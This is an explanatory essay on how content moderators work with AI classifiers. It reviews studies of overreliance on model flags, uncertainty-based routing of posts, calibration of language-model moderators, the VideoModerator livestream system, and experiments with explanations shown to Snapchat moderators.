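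When a model draws a box around a turtle in a sales video, a moderator can easily confirm that the video shows a turtle. But if the box turns out to contain a plastic toy, the moderator still can't conclude that the video is allowed, because the rest of it may break a rule.

A box marking the suspected violation saves little time when most flags are false and moderators must still watch the whole video. Suppose a moderator without a box takes five minutes on average to find a violation in a ten-minute video, and has to watch all ten minutes to rule one out. With a box, checking the marked spot takes 20 seconds. If 95% of flags are correct, the average review falls from 315 seconds to 50, even if the moderator watches the whole video whenever the box is wrong. If only 12% are correct, it falls from 564 seconds to 548. To save more time in that case, the platform would have to let moderators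 clear a video after dismissing the marked spot. It would then risk missing violations elsewhere in the video, as it already does with every unflagged video.

People also weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports experiments in which explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard to do unaided, and people relied on the model more when its explanations were hard to follow. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced overreliance. A moderator under pressure to finish a queue has an incentive to check less.

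An explanation that argues for the model's answer may save time by persuading people to accept it without checking. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that a language model had supposedly extracted from news articles, 30% of which were wrong. Correct judgements took an average of 45.8 seconds with the full article, 33.0 with three relevant passages, and 25.4 with a language model's explanation. Judging from the study's averages, people accepted about 60% of the wrong answers with the explanation, 26% with the article and 19% with the passages. The researchers had told the model to justify the answers, which probably made its explanations more misleading than they needed to be. Still, the explanations mostly gave people a reason to agree rather than something to check, as the passages did. Experiments with moderators have found smaller time savings from explanations,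 and only from some kinds.

### The case for judging before seeing the output

An alternative is to hide the model's output until the moderator has reached a view. This keeps the two assessments closer to independent, so that combining them by Bayes' rule makes sense. If moderators see the score first, their view already partly reflects it, and counting both gives the model too much weight.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, analyse a related mistake, in which people treat a model's advice as fresh evidence although it rests partly on what they already know. The harm depends on the overlap, which is the share of the model's information that the person already has. With little overlap, even people who make the mistake benefit from advice. With moderate overlap, a weak model's advice makes their decisions worse, so it is better to hide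 it until the model improves. With high overlap, showing the advice is never the best choice, and either the person or, if it is good enough, the model should decide alone. A one-line comment looks like a case of high overlap, since the filter and the moderator have the same text. Overlap is lower for a long video that the moderator skims, because the filter has scanned frames the moderator never saw.

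Experiments outside moderation confirm that advice sways people even when it is bad. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared people's estimates on a pathology task before and after they saw a model's prediction. The prediction received a weight of about 0.74 in their final answer when it was better than their own estimate, and 0.30 when it was worse. They could partly tell good advice from bad, but not well enough to ignore the bad. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), people shown recommended treatments followed good and poor advice to about the same extent.

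*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1% when people had access to AI advice, and from 39% to 7% when money was also at stake. A moderator who doesn't know usually passes the case to a specialist, so a confident score from the model could keep difficult posts from reaching one.

Judging a post before seeing the model's output also has drawbacks. Fok and Weld note that methods which force people to think before accepting advice tend to make decisions slower and more tiring. Moderators who have already committed to a judgement may also dismiss a correct flag, since earlier research reviewed in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) shows that people often discount advice that is far from their first judgement. The output can be only partly hidden, because moderators know that the filter flagged every post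 in the queue. Mixing in the unflagged posts that a platform audits would weaken that signal, but would require many extra reviews.

A platform can limit or delay what it shows moderators of the filter's output. It could record the moderator's view first and reopen only the cases where the flag is more likely to be right. In the queue of 4,000 flags for animals and health claims, the moderator would disagree with 1,650 flags. The platform would reopen only the 375 about animals, and 285 of those would be real violations. For long videos, it could show the moderator where to look from the start but withhold the label and score, so as not to suggest a conclusion. This would still draw the moderator's attention to the places the filter picked, but it would keep most of the time saving when the flag is right.

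## Simulations of which posts to send to people

Researchers can compare ways of choosing posts for review without employing moderators. They run a model over posts that people have already labelled, select some for review by a fixed rule, and treat the existing labels as the moderators' decisions. Repeating this with a different rule shows how many more violations it would catch with the same number of reviews. These simulations work well for measuring volume and accuracy, but they can't measure how hard the reviews are because no one reviews posts during the simulation.

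### One day of hate speech on Twitter

Tonneau and colleagues sampled 540,000 tweets from all the public tweets posted in a 24-hour period in September 2022. The sample covered eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and three native speakers labeled each tweet under Twitter's own hate speech policy. The 0.29% prevalence in the earlier worked example comes from these labels. Five months later, only 20.4% of the hateful tweets had disappeared, and users may have deleted some of those themselves. Hateful tweets were barely more likely to disappear than ordinary ones, whereas scams were 29 percentage points more likely and adult content 17 points more likely.

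To see whether software could have done better, the researchers ran widely used hate speech models on the tweets. The best in each language was Perspective, a comment-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, but no threshold gave both high precision and high recall. The researchers summarized performance with average precision, which is 1 for a model that ranks every hateful tweet above all the others and about 0.003 for a random order. Perspective scored 0.31 in French, 0.11 in English and 0.02 in Turkish. Many of its false alarms were insults or swearing that didn't target a protected group. Such tweets made up 38% of the top 0.5% by score.

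They also tried GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, three years after people wrote the tweets. It reached high recall only with very low precision. Part of the reason may be the instructions, which told the model to count "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as hate, while the annotators looked for direct attacks and incitement.

Newer models do better on benchmarks, but probably not well enough to remove tweets without human review. In Hu's tests, GPT-5.4 mini wrongly flagged 9.7% of harmless items and missed 19.4% of harmful ones. To check the benchmark, Hu also had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items, and they appear to have matched about 94% of the existing labels. If 0.29% of posts were hateful, those error rates would mean that only about 2% of the posts flagged by GPT-5.4 mini were hateful, and about 4% of those flagged by the larger models. Ordinary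 tweets are mostly easier to classify than benchmark items, so the real figures could be much higher. But for a model to catch 90% of hateful tweets and be right in even half its flags, it could wrongly flag only about one in 380 harmless tweets.

The same poor classifier can still help decide what people should read first. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. In a million tweets, that would be 32,000 tweets, about 1,450 of them hateful. Removing all 32,000 would mean 21 wrongful removals for every correct one. But a moderator reading them would find a hateful tweet about once in every 22, compared with once in every 345 in a random order. A classifier that removes posts has to be right about nearly all the posts it picks, while one that ranks them for moderators to check only has to put violations much nearer the top than chance would.

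Tonneau and colleagues then simulated moderators working down such a ranking. They multiplied each tweet's hate score by the logarithm of one plus its likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes, which put spreading hateful tweets first. Each moderator reviewed 100 tweets an hour for eight hours, and three moderators judged each tweet, so every extra moderator added 267 reviewed tweets a day. The researchers took staffing figures from a 2023 filing by X (formerly Twitter) and assumed that 31% of moderators worked on hate speech. With that many moderators, review would have prevented 24.5% of users' exposure to hate on average across six languages, but almost none in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese.

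Preventing 80% of exposure to hateful tweets in all eight languages would take 21,665 moderators and 7.9% of Twitter's annual revenue, or 7,222 moderators and 2.6% of revenue if one person judged each tweet. Finding 80% of the hateful tweets would cost about twice as much, because two thirds of hateful tweets got no engagement in the first ten minutes. For English alone, preventing 80% of exposure would cost 1.3% of revenue, far below the maximum fine of 10% under the UK's Online Safety Act. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate speech persists because of how platforms allocate resources rather than because of technical limits.

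The simulations are good evidence that ranking is accurate enough, but the plan would give moderators a very repetitive job. The 21,665 moderators would review about 5.8 million tweets a day, while people posted only about 225,000 hateful ones a day in those languages. Even if the queue contained all of them, at least 96% of it would not be hateful.

The exposure figures are also less certain than they look. The simulation ranks tweets partly by their engagement in the first ten minutes, then counts that same engagement as exposure prevented, even though it happened before anyone could review the tweet. The result holds only if later exposure closely follows early engagement. The simulation also assumes that moderators remove every hateful tweet they review. Of 423 hateful tweets checked, all three annotators had marked only 103 as hateful, and just one annotator had marked 169. If moderators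 disagreed as much as the annotators did, a majority vote would leave those 169 tweets, or 40% of the total, online.

### Sending the posts the model is least sure about

If a platform lets its model remove posts without review, sorting the review queue from highest score to lowest wastes moderators' time, because the model is most likely to be right about the posts at the top. Routing by uncertainty sends moderators the posts the model is most likely to get wrong. For a calibrated score *p*, a common measure of uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 0.5. Suppose moderators have time to review two of five posts, which score 0.97, 0.90, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.02. Routing by score sends them the posts at 0.97 and 0.90, while routing by uncertainty sends them the posts at 0.55 and 0.40 and leaves the other three to the model.

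Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, compared the two rules on recorded comments. They trained models on Wikipedia discussions and tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on comments from news sites, with people reviewing between 0.1% and 20% of the total. They defined review efficiency as the share of reviews that correct a mistake by the model. If people review a share *α* of the comments and never make mistakes, then

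$$\text{combined accuracy} = \text{model accuracy} + \alpha \times \text{review efficiency}$$

Routing by uncertainty improved review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points, but this advantage shrank as people reviewed more comments and eventually reversed. The reversal came sooner on the news comments, only 2.5% of which were toxic. On the Wikipedia comments, changing the routing rule improved the combined system more than any change of model did. Kivlichan and colleagues note that some platforms may require a moderator to approve every removal. Those platforms can't leave high-scoring posts to the model, so they suggest sending people a mixture of high-scoring and uncertain posts.

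Andersen and Maalej (2022), in *Efficient, Uncertainty-based Moderation of Neural Networks Text Classifiers*, recommend that moderators stop reviewing when the gain over reviewing posts at random is largest, since each further review then adds less than a random one would. In their test on toxic Wikipedia comments, a small language model was right 94.1% of the time on its own. After a simulated moderator reviewed the 23.9% of comments the model was least certain about, accuracy rose to 99.4%. The model had made most of the remaining mistakes with high confidence, and this method never sends high-confidence cases to people.

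A model's uncertainty can also determine which posts people label for training. *TAR on Social Media* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) applies technology-assisted review, a method lawyers use to find relevant documents in large collections. People label a small batch, the model learns from it and selects the next batch, and the cycle repeats. Eventually people review the remaining posts from the top of the model's ranking until they reach the paper's target of finding 80% of the violations.

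On Wikipedia comments, finding that share took about 21,000 reviews when the model picked uncertain comments for training and 47,000 when it trained on random ones, a saving of 55%. On the question-and-answer site ASKfm, the saving was 28%. Both figures assume that the platform knows when it has reached 80%, which in practice requires a separate audit.

Yang and colleagues also found that the choice between high scores and uncertain scores mattered much less for rare violations. Picking uncertain comments was clearly better for a violation found in 13% of comments, but the two methods gave similar results when the violation occurred in less than 2%, because even the highest-scoring comments were doubtful. Below 0.5, *p*(1 − *p*) increases with *p*, so if no post has a calibrated score above 0.5, both methods put the posts in the same order. Routing by uncertainty would therefore change the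 queue very little for something as rare and hard to classify as hate speech on Twitter. It matters more for violations such as nudity, which a model can often identify with near certainty.

### Predicting when a language model is wrong

A language model's answer doesn't come with a single obvious score, so Bachar and colleagues trained a second, much simpler model to predict from several signals whether the answer was right. The language model answered each moderation question with one of four numbers, meaning "no", "yes", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition".

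Some of the signals came from the probabilities the model gave to its possible answers, such as the probability of the top answer, its lead over the second, and the spread of probability across the top five. Others came from the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 100, and from whether it had chosen one of the two inconclusive answers. A linear model combined all of these into a probability that the answer was right, and posts with a probability below a threshold went to a person. The answer probabilities were usually the most useful signals, and leaving out the stated confidence raised costs by about 5% to 15%.

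The first test by Bachar and colleagues used about 900 decisions on English texts, 150 of which the language model had got wrong. With GPT-4o mini, the best simple rule, based on how far the top answer led the next one, sent 331 decisions to people. The combined predictor sent 148. They put the predictor's cost at $38, compared with $132 for the simple rule and $127 for trusting the language model every time.

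The $38 figure is much too low because the formula counts the benefit of catching an error twice. It charges nothing for a caught error and then also subtracts the cost of missing it. The published totals imply that a missed error costs about 85 cents and a review about 54 cents, and that around 100 of the 148 escalated decisions were wrong. The 148 reviews and 50 missed errors would therefore cost about $120, only slightly less than trusting every answer. By the same calculation, the simple rule would cost over $200.

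The combined predictor is still much better than the simple rule, but at these prices review roughly breaks even, because the language model was wrong on about two thirds of the decisions people reviewed. Review is worthwhile only when that share is above 64%.

The gains were less consistent on short videos. By the researchers' formula, costs fell from $37 to $22 with GPT-4o mini but didn't fall with the open models Qwen and Llama. With Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, using the predictor cost slightly more than trusting every answer.

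Asking the language models to reason step by step before answering inflated their confidence and made it less calibrated. This is probably because once a model has written an argument for an answer, it gives that answer a very high probability even if the argument is bad. Bachar and colleagues left this method out of their reported results. Models trained to reason may not have this problem. Hu compared a small Llama model with a version trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 37 percentage points for the original and 11 for the reasoning version.

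The two inconclusive answers could also help moderators directly. Bachar and colleagues propose sending cases with unclear evidence to senior reviewers and using cases with an unclear rule to improve the policy. A note that the rule may not cover a post would show the moderator why the post is in the queue without suggesting a verdict. The study didn't test whether moderators would find such notes useful.

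### Correcting overconfidence doesn't change the order

Hu examined the calibration of six general-purpose models in detail and found them all overconfident. Hu corrected for this with temperature scaling, a standard method that divides the log-odds of a model's answer by a constant, and chose each model's constant using half of the labelled items. The constants ranged from 2.7, which lowers a stated confidence of 97% to 78%, to 9.0, which lowers it to 60%. On the other half of the items, the correction reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

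The correction changes every score but keeps the scores in the same order, so a platform that sends the least certain tenth of its posts to human reviewers would send the same ones as before. A platform that sends every post scored below 90% confidence would send many more.

How much review helps depends on whether the model's errors are concentrated among its least confident answers. Hu simulated people correcting the half of the items the model was least confident about, and measured the error rate on the other half. For Qwen2.5 32B it was 4.4%, compared with 13.6% over all the items. For OLMo 2 7B it was 24.7%, compared with 32.2%. OLMo had the lowest calibration error of the five models Hu formally ranked, so good calibration doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence separates its mistakes from its correct answers.

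For all six models, the answer probabilities ranked posts for human review better than the stated confidence did. This could be a problem for platforms using commercial reasoning models, since OpenAI's interface does not provide those probabilities for GPT-5.4 mini.

Confident false alarms are another weakness of routing by uncertainty. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of harmless items, and its confidence on harmless items was off by an average of 73 percentage points. If a platform acted on confident answers without review, it would wrongly remove many of these items, which would lighten moderators' workload but harm users. Hu also tested four models built for moderation. They raised fewer false alarms on average, but two of them missed 35% and 50% of the harmful items.

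### Models compared with professional reviewers

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi et al., 2025) compared six models with professional reviewers on 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The task was brand safety, which means keeping ads away from content that advertisers want to avoid. The categories were drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content.

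| | Precision | Recall | Cost for 1,500 videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional reviewers | 98% | 97% | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 98% | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 87% | 95% | $28 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 83% | $419 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash found as many of the risky videos as people did, at about a seventeenth of the cost, but raised many more false alarms. Levi and colleagues suggest using a model like this as a first filter and having people check what it flags. But 55% of the test videos were risky, and the model's figures imply that it wrongly flagged over a fifth of the safe ones. At the same error rates, if only one upload in 100 were risky, about 4% of its flags would be right.

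The comparison probably also overstates the reviewers' accuracy. The labels came from the reviewers, and a senior colleague checked a sample of their decisions. Someone checking an answer may be more inclined to accept it than to reach a different one independently. The models are also several generations old, so the gap in accuracy has probably narrowed.

The individual failures help explain why disagreements are hard to settle. All six models wrongly labelled a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content. All six also correctly classified a video about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, as containing death or injury, after the first reviewer had marked it as safe and the senior colleague had corrected the mistake. A moderator could not tell from the models' verdicts alone which of the two to trust.

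### Fewer but harder cases

Sending people only the uncertain posts reduces the number of reviews more than it reduces the work. The review and error counts in the table below come from Andersen and Maalej's test on 10,000 toxic and harmless comments. They didn't measure review times, so the times in the table are assumptions, chosen to average 18 seconds over all the comments.

| | All comments | Least certain | The rest |
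|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 10,000 | 2,390 | 7,610 |
| Model's mistakes | 590 | 527 | 63 |
| Share the model gets wrong | 5.9% | 22% | 0.8% |
| Seconds per review (assumed) | 18 | 40 | 11 |
| Hours of review | 50 | 27 | 23 |

Routing by uncertainty cuts the number of reviews by 76%, but with these times it cuts the hours by only 47%, because the average review takes more than twice as long. Moderators also lose the easy cases that used to break up the day. Yang and colleagues and Tonneau and colleagues assume the same review time for every post, so their simulations can't show this increase in the average. Bachar and colleagues also assume a fixed cost per review, but acknowledge that real costs vary.

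People also make more mistakes on hard cases, but Andersen and Maalej assume that moderators make none. With a perfect moderator, 63 mistakes remain in the 10,000 comments. If the moderator got 10% of the uncertain comments wrong, about 300 mistakes would remain, and at 22%, review would not improve accuracy. In general, routing helps only if the moderator's error rate on the selected posts is lower than the model's.

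How easily a moderator can settle a post depends on why the model is uncertain about it. Kivlichan and colleagues distinguish two causes. The model may have seen too few similar examples, as with a new slang word or a misspelled slur, and a moderator who recognises the word can decide quickly. Or people themselves may disagree about such posts, in which case one more person's opinion doesn't settle the question. The usual uncertainty scores don't separate the two causes, so the queue contains both kinds of post.

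The simulations also leave out any influence of the model on the moderator. The people who supplied the recorded labels for Twitter, Wikipedia and the news sites did so without seeing a model's output, so the simulations can't test whether opaque outputs or disagreements make the work harder.

This omission matters most where routing works best. If the moderator makes no mistakes, review efficiency is the share of reviews in which the moderator disagrees with the model. It was 22% in Andersen and Maalej's test and about two thirds in the test by Bachar and colleagues. If showing the model's verdict saves 6 seconds when the moderator agrees and adds 12 when they disagree, as in the earlier example, it would save an average of 2 seconds per review in the first test and add 6 in the second.

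A moderator swayed by the model's verdict would do more damage. In the test by Bachar and colleagues, the total cost would rise from about $120 to nearly $140 if people wrongly confirmed one in five of the model's mistakes that reached them. The company would then do better to skip the reviews and always trust the model. This strengthens the case for hiding the model's verdict until the moderator has made a decision.

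## The video moderation study that described the burden

In 2021, Tang and colleagues, including researchers from Zhejiang University and Alibaba, studied how moderators of sales livestreams react to a model's output, which simulations can't show. Moderation tools at the time showed little of that output, on the principle that people review faster when they have less to look at. Tang and colleagues thought moderators would do better if they could also see what the model had found and where.

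The researchers built a system called VideoModerator and justified it partly by the burden of deciding whether the model or the moderator is right, though they cite a textbook chapter on the limitations of deep learning for the models' low accuracy and opacity. VideoModerator's models are long out of date, so their error rates are mainly of historical interest, but people's reactions to the errors may have changed less.

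### How VideoModerator scores and displays a video

The company where Tang and colleagues tested the system had four policies, which covered false advertising, protected products, sensitive content such as violence, and "inappropriate business", such as sending buyers to a rival platform. With help from two industry experts, the researchers broke these policies down into more than 100 risk tags for images and risk words for speech.

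Different models handle different groups of tags. For example, one detects objects such as protected animals, while another examines short clips because some kinds of misbehaviour don't show in a single frame. If several models score the same tag, the system adds their scores and rescales the total.

The risk score described earlier uses only the highest number from each frame and each stretch of audio, because most tags and risk words are irrelevant to most of a video. If one tag out of 100 scores 0.9 and the rest score zero, the average is 0.009, which would hide an obvious violation.

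The system can miss brief violations because it samples one frame per second, or one every two seconds in long videos. A QR code that appears for half a second has a 50% chance of falling between the sampled frames of a short video and a 75% chance in a long one. Newer systems still miss such violations. In *Complementing Text Based Moderation with Multimodal Grounding* (2026), a paper on fraud in short videos, about a third of the errors examined were missed visual events. Most of these were QR codes shown for less than a second or gestures made while the host spoke off screen.

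The neural network that later replaced the formula works from the tags and risk words, not from the original video, so it can't detect a violation that the earlier models missed. Retraining on moderators' decisions is also harder for speech than for images, because a moderator labels a video with the policy it violated, such as false advertising, and that label doesn't identify which words violated the policy.

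VideoModerator presents its findings in three linked displays. A timeline under the video player has coloured segments that show which policy each part of the video may break, and clicking a segment plays that part. Tang and colleagues rejected a version that marked only the riskiest moments, because moderators might skip violations elsewhere. They also rejected a continuous graph of risk as too cluttered.

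The frame display groups similar frames into shots and similar shots into scenes, and arranges them chronologically. It shows each scene as its riskiest frame, surrounded by a ring showing the tag scores. The audio display has a bar chart of the most frequent risk words and a map of when the streamer said them, so a moderator can scan the speech without listening to it.

Tang and colleagues illustrate the system with a fictional moderator called Alan, who reviews an advertisement for orange juice. Using the frame display, he finds a QR code for a rival platform and then a picture of a turtle. He doesn't know what is wrong with the picture until he hovers over the ring and reads that the turtle is a protected species. At another moment, the frame display shows no risk, but he learns from the audio display that the streamers said the juice could cure any disease.

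Alan learns something about the turtle from the tag that he would not have known from looking at it. But he doesn't recognise the species, so he confirms a violation based on a tag he can't check.

### Eighty moderators and a risk timeline

The first test was a field pilot of the timeline, run before the other two displays existed. Tang and colleagues added the timeline to the company's usual review tool, and 80 professional moderators did their normal work with it for five days. The researchers measured how fast the moderators reviewed videos and what share of violations they missed. To find the misses, they had randomly chosen moderators review 10% of the videos again and treated the final review as correct. Compared with the company's historical figures, the moderators worked 22.1% faster and their rate of missed violations was 81% lower.

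For someone who reviews 10,000 clips a day, this would mean about 2,200 more clips in the same hours. The gain is plausible because moderators at this company watched very little of each clip. The company cut livestreams lasting several hours into hundreds of clips. If it cut a three-hour stream into 300, each would last 36 seconds, and a moderator would spend less than three seconds on it. At that speed moderators can only glance at a few frames, and a timeline that shows them where to look could easily improve speed and accuracy.

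However, no comparison group used the old tool during the same five days. The moderators may have had an easier week, or may have worked harder because they knew researchers were studying their logs. These could plausibly explain much of the increase in speed, but are less likely to explain an 81% fall in missed violations. The researchers don't report the miss rates themselves, so the rate could have fallen from 10% to 1.9% or from 1% to 0.19%, which would mean very different things for the platform.

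The second reviewers may also have overlooked some violations that the first reviewers missed. The paper doesn't mention a different tool for second reviews, so both reviewers probably saw the same timeline. If the timeline showed no risk where a violation occurred, both could easily have missed it.

A more serious problem is that the pilot didn't measure wrongful removals. If moderators accepted whatever the timeline suggested, they would work faster and miss fewer violations, so the two published figures would look just as good even though the moderators would also remove more harmless videos.

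### High recall and an undefined accuracy

In the second test, Tang and colleagues ran the models without moderators on 400 million frames and 36 million audio clips from about 100,000 livestreams on the company's platform. To limit computing power, they tested only sensitive content, using 21 tags for explicit images and 11 words for abusive speech. The filter's recall was 99.5%. The models' average "accuracy" was 33.2% for audio and 35% for video.

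The paper doesn't define accuracy. The term probably means precision, in which case about two out of three flags were false alarms. This would fit the paper's statements that moderators have to review many normal videos and that platforms sacrifice accuracy to get higher recall.

If accuracy meant the share of items classified correctly, the models would be nearly useless. Violations are rare, so a model with 35% accuracy would wrongly flag about 65% of harmless items. Accuracy could also mean how often the models chose the right tag.

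Even if the figures measure precision, they may not describe the review queue. They come from the models that detect tags and risk words, while the 99.5% recall is for the classifier that uses those detections to select videos. A precision of 35% is therefore only a rough guess at what moderators would see. The recall is also hard to assess because the paper doesn't explain how the researchers found the violations that the classifier missed.

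### Twelve people in a laboratory

The third test compared the complete VideoModerator with a tool that showed no model findings. The 12 volunteers had an average age of 24, and only two had done work related to video moderation. After 20 minutes of training, they reviewed videos and labelled each one as normal or as breaking one of the four policies. The models had flagged all 20 videos, 18 for the test and two for practice. Experts judged that 15 of the 20 broke a rule and five were harmless.

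With VideoModerator, participants took an average of 32.5 seconds per video and chose the right label 72% of the time. With the simpler tool, they took 39.6 seconds and were right 62% of the time. VideoModerator therefore cut the time per video by 18%, about the same as in the pilot, where a 22.1% increase in speed meant about 18% less time.

The videos lasted 8.6 minutes on average, so participants saw less than a tenth of the footage with either tool. The test therefore mostly measured how well people could find the important moment in a video they had no time to watch in full.

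The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Each participant seems to have reviewed half of the videos with each tool, which gives 108 judgements per tool, so a difference of ten percentage points is about 11 judgements. Even if all the judgements were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 2 points less accurate with VideoModerator to 22 points more accurate.

The simpler tool was a modified copy of Microsoft's Content Moderator, with a video player and the same still frames. It is a weak baseline for arguing that moderators need VideoModerator's displays, because the test can't show whether a simple list of time markers would have helped as much. The commercial service returned such markers for adult content in videos, according to Microsoft's *What is Azure Content Moderator?*

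Eight participants started with the frame display and two with the audio display. They used the timeline mainly as a final check, and one person used it only to confirm that a video was normal. This is risky because a timeline with no marked risks may mean only that the models missed the violation. Because the timeline was mainly a final check, the laboratory test also provides poor support for the pilot, which had tested only the timeline.

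### Task T14

Participants took longer with VideoModerator on three of the 18 tasks. In task T2, a seller played a video game for 40 minutes, and the constantly changing scenes filled the frame display with groups of frames. Participants took longer to look through them but found the violation more often than with the simpler tool. The paper lists T11 as another slow task but then explains T4, which is probably a slip. In T4, the violation came at the end of the video, and people using the simpler tool missed it because they skimmed.

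In T14, the models flagged a harmless video. Tang and colleagues report that people using VideoModerator spent longer "thinking whether the machine-generated insights were correct". People with the simpler tool saw nothing that contradicted their own judgement, so they decided quickly, and they did about as well.

This is direct evidence for the burden that the paper's introduction describes, but there is very little of it. Probably only six people reviewed T14 with VideoModerator, and most participants had never worked in moderation. The paper also doesn't explain how the researchers knew what the participants were thinking. The interview questions it lists are about which displays people used, in what order they used them, and how the displays could be improved.

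False alarms don't always seem to cause this kind of delay. The model wrongly flagged all five harmless videos, and even if the researchers used two of them for practice, the other three were among the 18 test videos. If T11 and T4 are the same task, T14 was the only harmless video that took longer with VideoModerator, so participants were no slower with it on at least two other false alarms. They may have quickly seen that the model was wrong.

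Still, the laboratory result doesn't show that VideoModerator would save time in a queue with more false alarms. Suppose it saved 11.5 seconds on every correct flag and added 6 seconds to every false alarm. With three correct flags for each false alarm, as in the test, it would save an average of about 7 seconds per video, which matches the result. If only 35% of the flags were correct, it would save almost no time. The pilot is better evidence because its moderators worked on the company's real queue, including its false alarms, and were still faster than before.

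### Whether to show moderators more or less

Tang and colleagues conclude that extra information helps moderators if it is simple, easy to interpret, and close to the content it describes. T2 and T14 suggest the older rule is also partly right, since people were slower when the display was crowded or the model was wrong.

The more recent *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) found that showing the models' findings made reviews slower. People reviewed AI-generated product advertisements for the advertising company Anoki, looking for mistakes such as a garbled label or a suitcase with a misplaced wheel, not for content that broke a platform's rules. For 60 of the advertisements, the researchers compared reviews with the models' findings shown and hidden.

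| | Findings shown | Findings hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per advertisement | 4.1 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| Scenes where reviewers marked the product wrong | 58% | 26% |
| The same, for one person who reviewed them both ways | 57% | 19% |
| That person's first, middle and last 20 advertisements | 61%, 50%, 59% | 25%, 21%, 12% |

Some of the extra time came from the review page, which required reviewers to accept or reject every finding and answer every question that a model had flagged. But the reviewers who couldn't see the findings also marked far fewer mistakes, so they may have been faster partly because they overlooked more. Time alone doesn't explain why they marked fewer. Even when reviews with hidden findings lasted at least 4.1 minutes, reviewers marked only 35% of scenes, compared with 65% for the same advertisements when the findings were visible.

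It is less clear whether the extra marks were correct. On separate scenes that people had labelled without seeing any findings, only 46% of the product model's flags were right, yet reviewers accepted 75% of its findings. They may have relied on the model too much, but Agarwaal and colleagues point out that the reviewed advertisements also probably contained more mistakes. The model flagged 70% of the scenes in those advertisements, compared with 47% of the separately labelled ones. If its error rates were the same on both sets, about 65% of the reviewed scenes had a real mistake and about 84% of the flags were right. Most of the extra marks could then well be correct. Reviewers also didn't accept everything, and rejected 153 of 187 flags for mispronounced words.

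The person who reviewed the advertisements both with and without the findings became much less thorough without them. Their median review time fell from 4.4 minutes for the first 20 advertisements to 1.5 minutes for the last 20, and they marked about half as many scenes. A tool that shows less may therefore seem efficient because reviewers have stopped looking carefully. However, this person had already reviewed the same advertisements with the findings two weeks earlier, so they may simply have been bored.

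An experiment with 917 people found a slowdown similar to the one on T14, and many participants never questioned the model. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, asked people factual questions about online videos and gave some of them an AI assistant. For some participants, the assistant was helpful for two rounds, then gave mostly wrong answers in the third.

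In the third round, people with a helpful assistant spent 15.1% less time on videos shorter than a minute and 37.1% less on longer ones than people with no assistant. Those with a misleading assistant spent 1.5% more time on short videos and only 24.1% less on longer ones. Møller and colleagues suggest that some people became suspicious and spent time checking the answers.

Participants with the misleading assistant asked it a question and then checked the video in only about 15% of cases. When they answered without watching the relevant part, they were right only about 20% of the time, though they remained almost as confident as everyone else.

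Later video systems were designed to limit how much moderators have to look at. Deodhar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews*, capped the number of hints in Google's review tool to avoid overloading moderators. *Complementing Text Based Moderation with Multimodal Grounding* proposes showing reviewers only the suspicious part of a video, which averages 106 seconds in full, but doesn't measure how much time this saves.

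However, limiting a review to what the model has flagged can miss many problems. The reviewers in the advertising study also checked each script for unsupported claims and awkward wording. Agarwaal and colleagues calculate that if the review page had shown the script question only when the model found a problem, it would have left the question out of 60 of the 88 reviews in which people marked a problem.

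## Experiments on how explanations and suggestions change judgments

In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger experiment than VideoModerator's laboratory test, using short text posts instead of videos. They timed 25 professional Snapchat moderators as each judged 2,400 posts.

### General policy text and tagged phrases

Each moderator judged 800 posts on each of three versions of the review screen. One version showed only the post. Another added the text of the rule the post supposedly broke, which a platform can attach automatically once a model has picked a category. The third marked phrases in the post and labelled each one with its role in the violation. For the post "immigrants are parasites", the policy text would be a general sentence about dehumanising comparisons that could accompany thousands of other posts. The labels would identify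 "immigrants" as the target and a protected group, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

Moderators took an average of 18.14 seconds a post. The policy text changed this by an estimated 0.02 seconds, and an average change of more than about 0.6 seconds in either direction is unlikely. The tagged phrases saved 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 2 seconds. Neither changed accuracy significantly.

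Experienced moderators already know the policy, so they learn little from its text. In a survey afterwards, 80% said they had looked at it only when in doubt, and 12% had ignored it. By contrast, 60% said they had used the tags consistently, 32% when in doubt, and 8% not at all.

The saving of 1.34 seconds a post is modest. It would cut about eight hours from the 113-hour review of the hate speech queue in the earlier example, while halving the filter's false alarms would cut 50.

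Moderators also differed widely. Without explanations, the fastest took 6.6 seconds a post and the slowest 45. Tags made nine of the 25 significantly faster and three slower, while the policy text made five faster and seven slower. Yet 21 preferred the tagged version, many more than the nine who were significantly faster with it, so their preference is weak evidence that tags save time. They may have liked tags for another reason, such as needing less concentration, which the experiment didn't measure.

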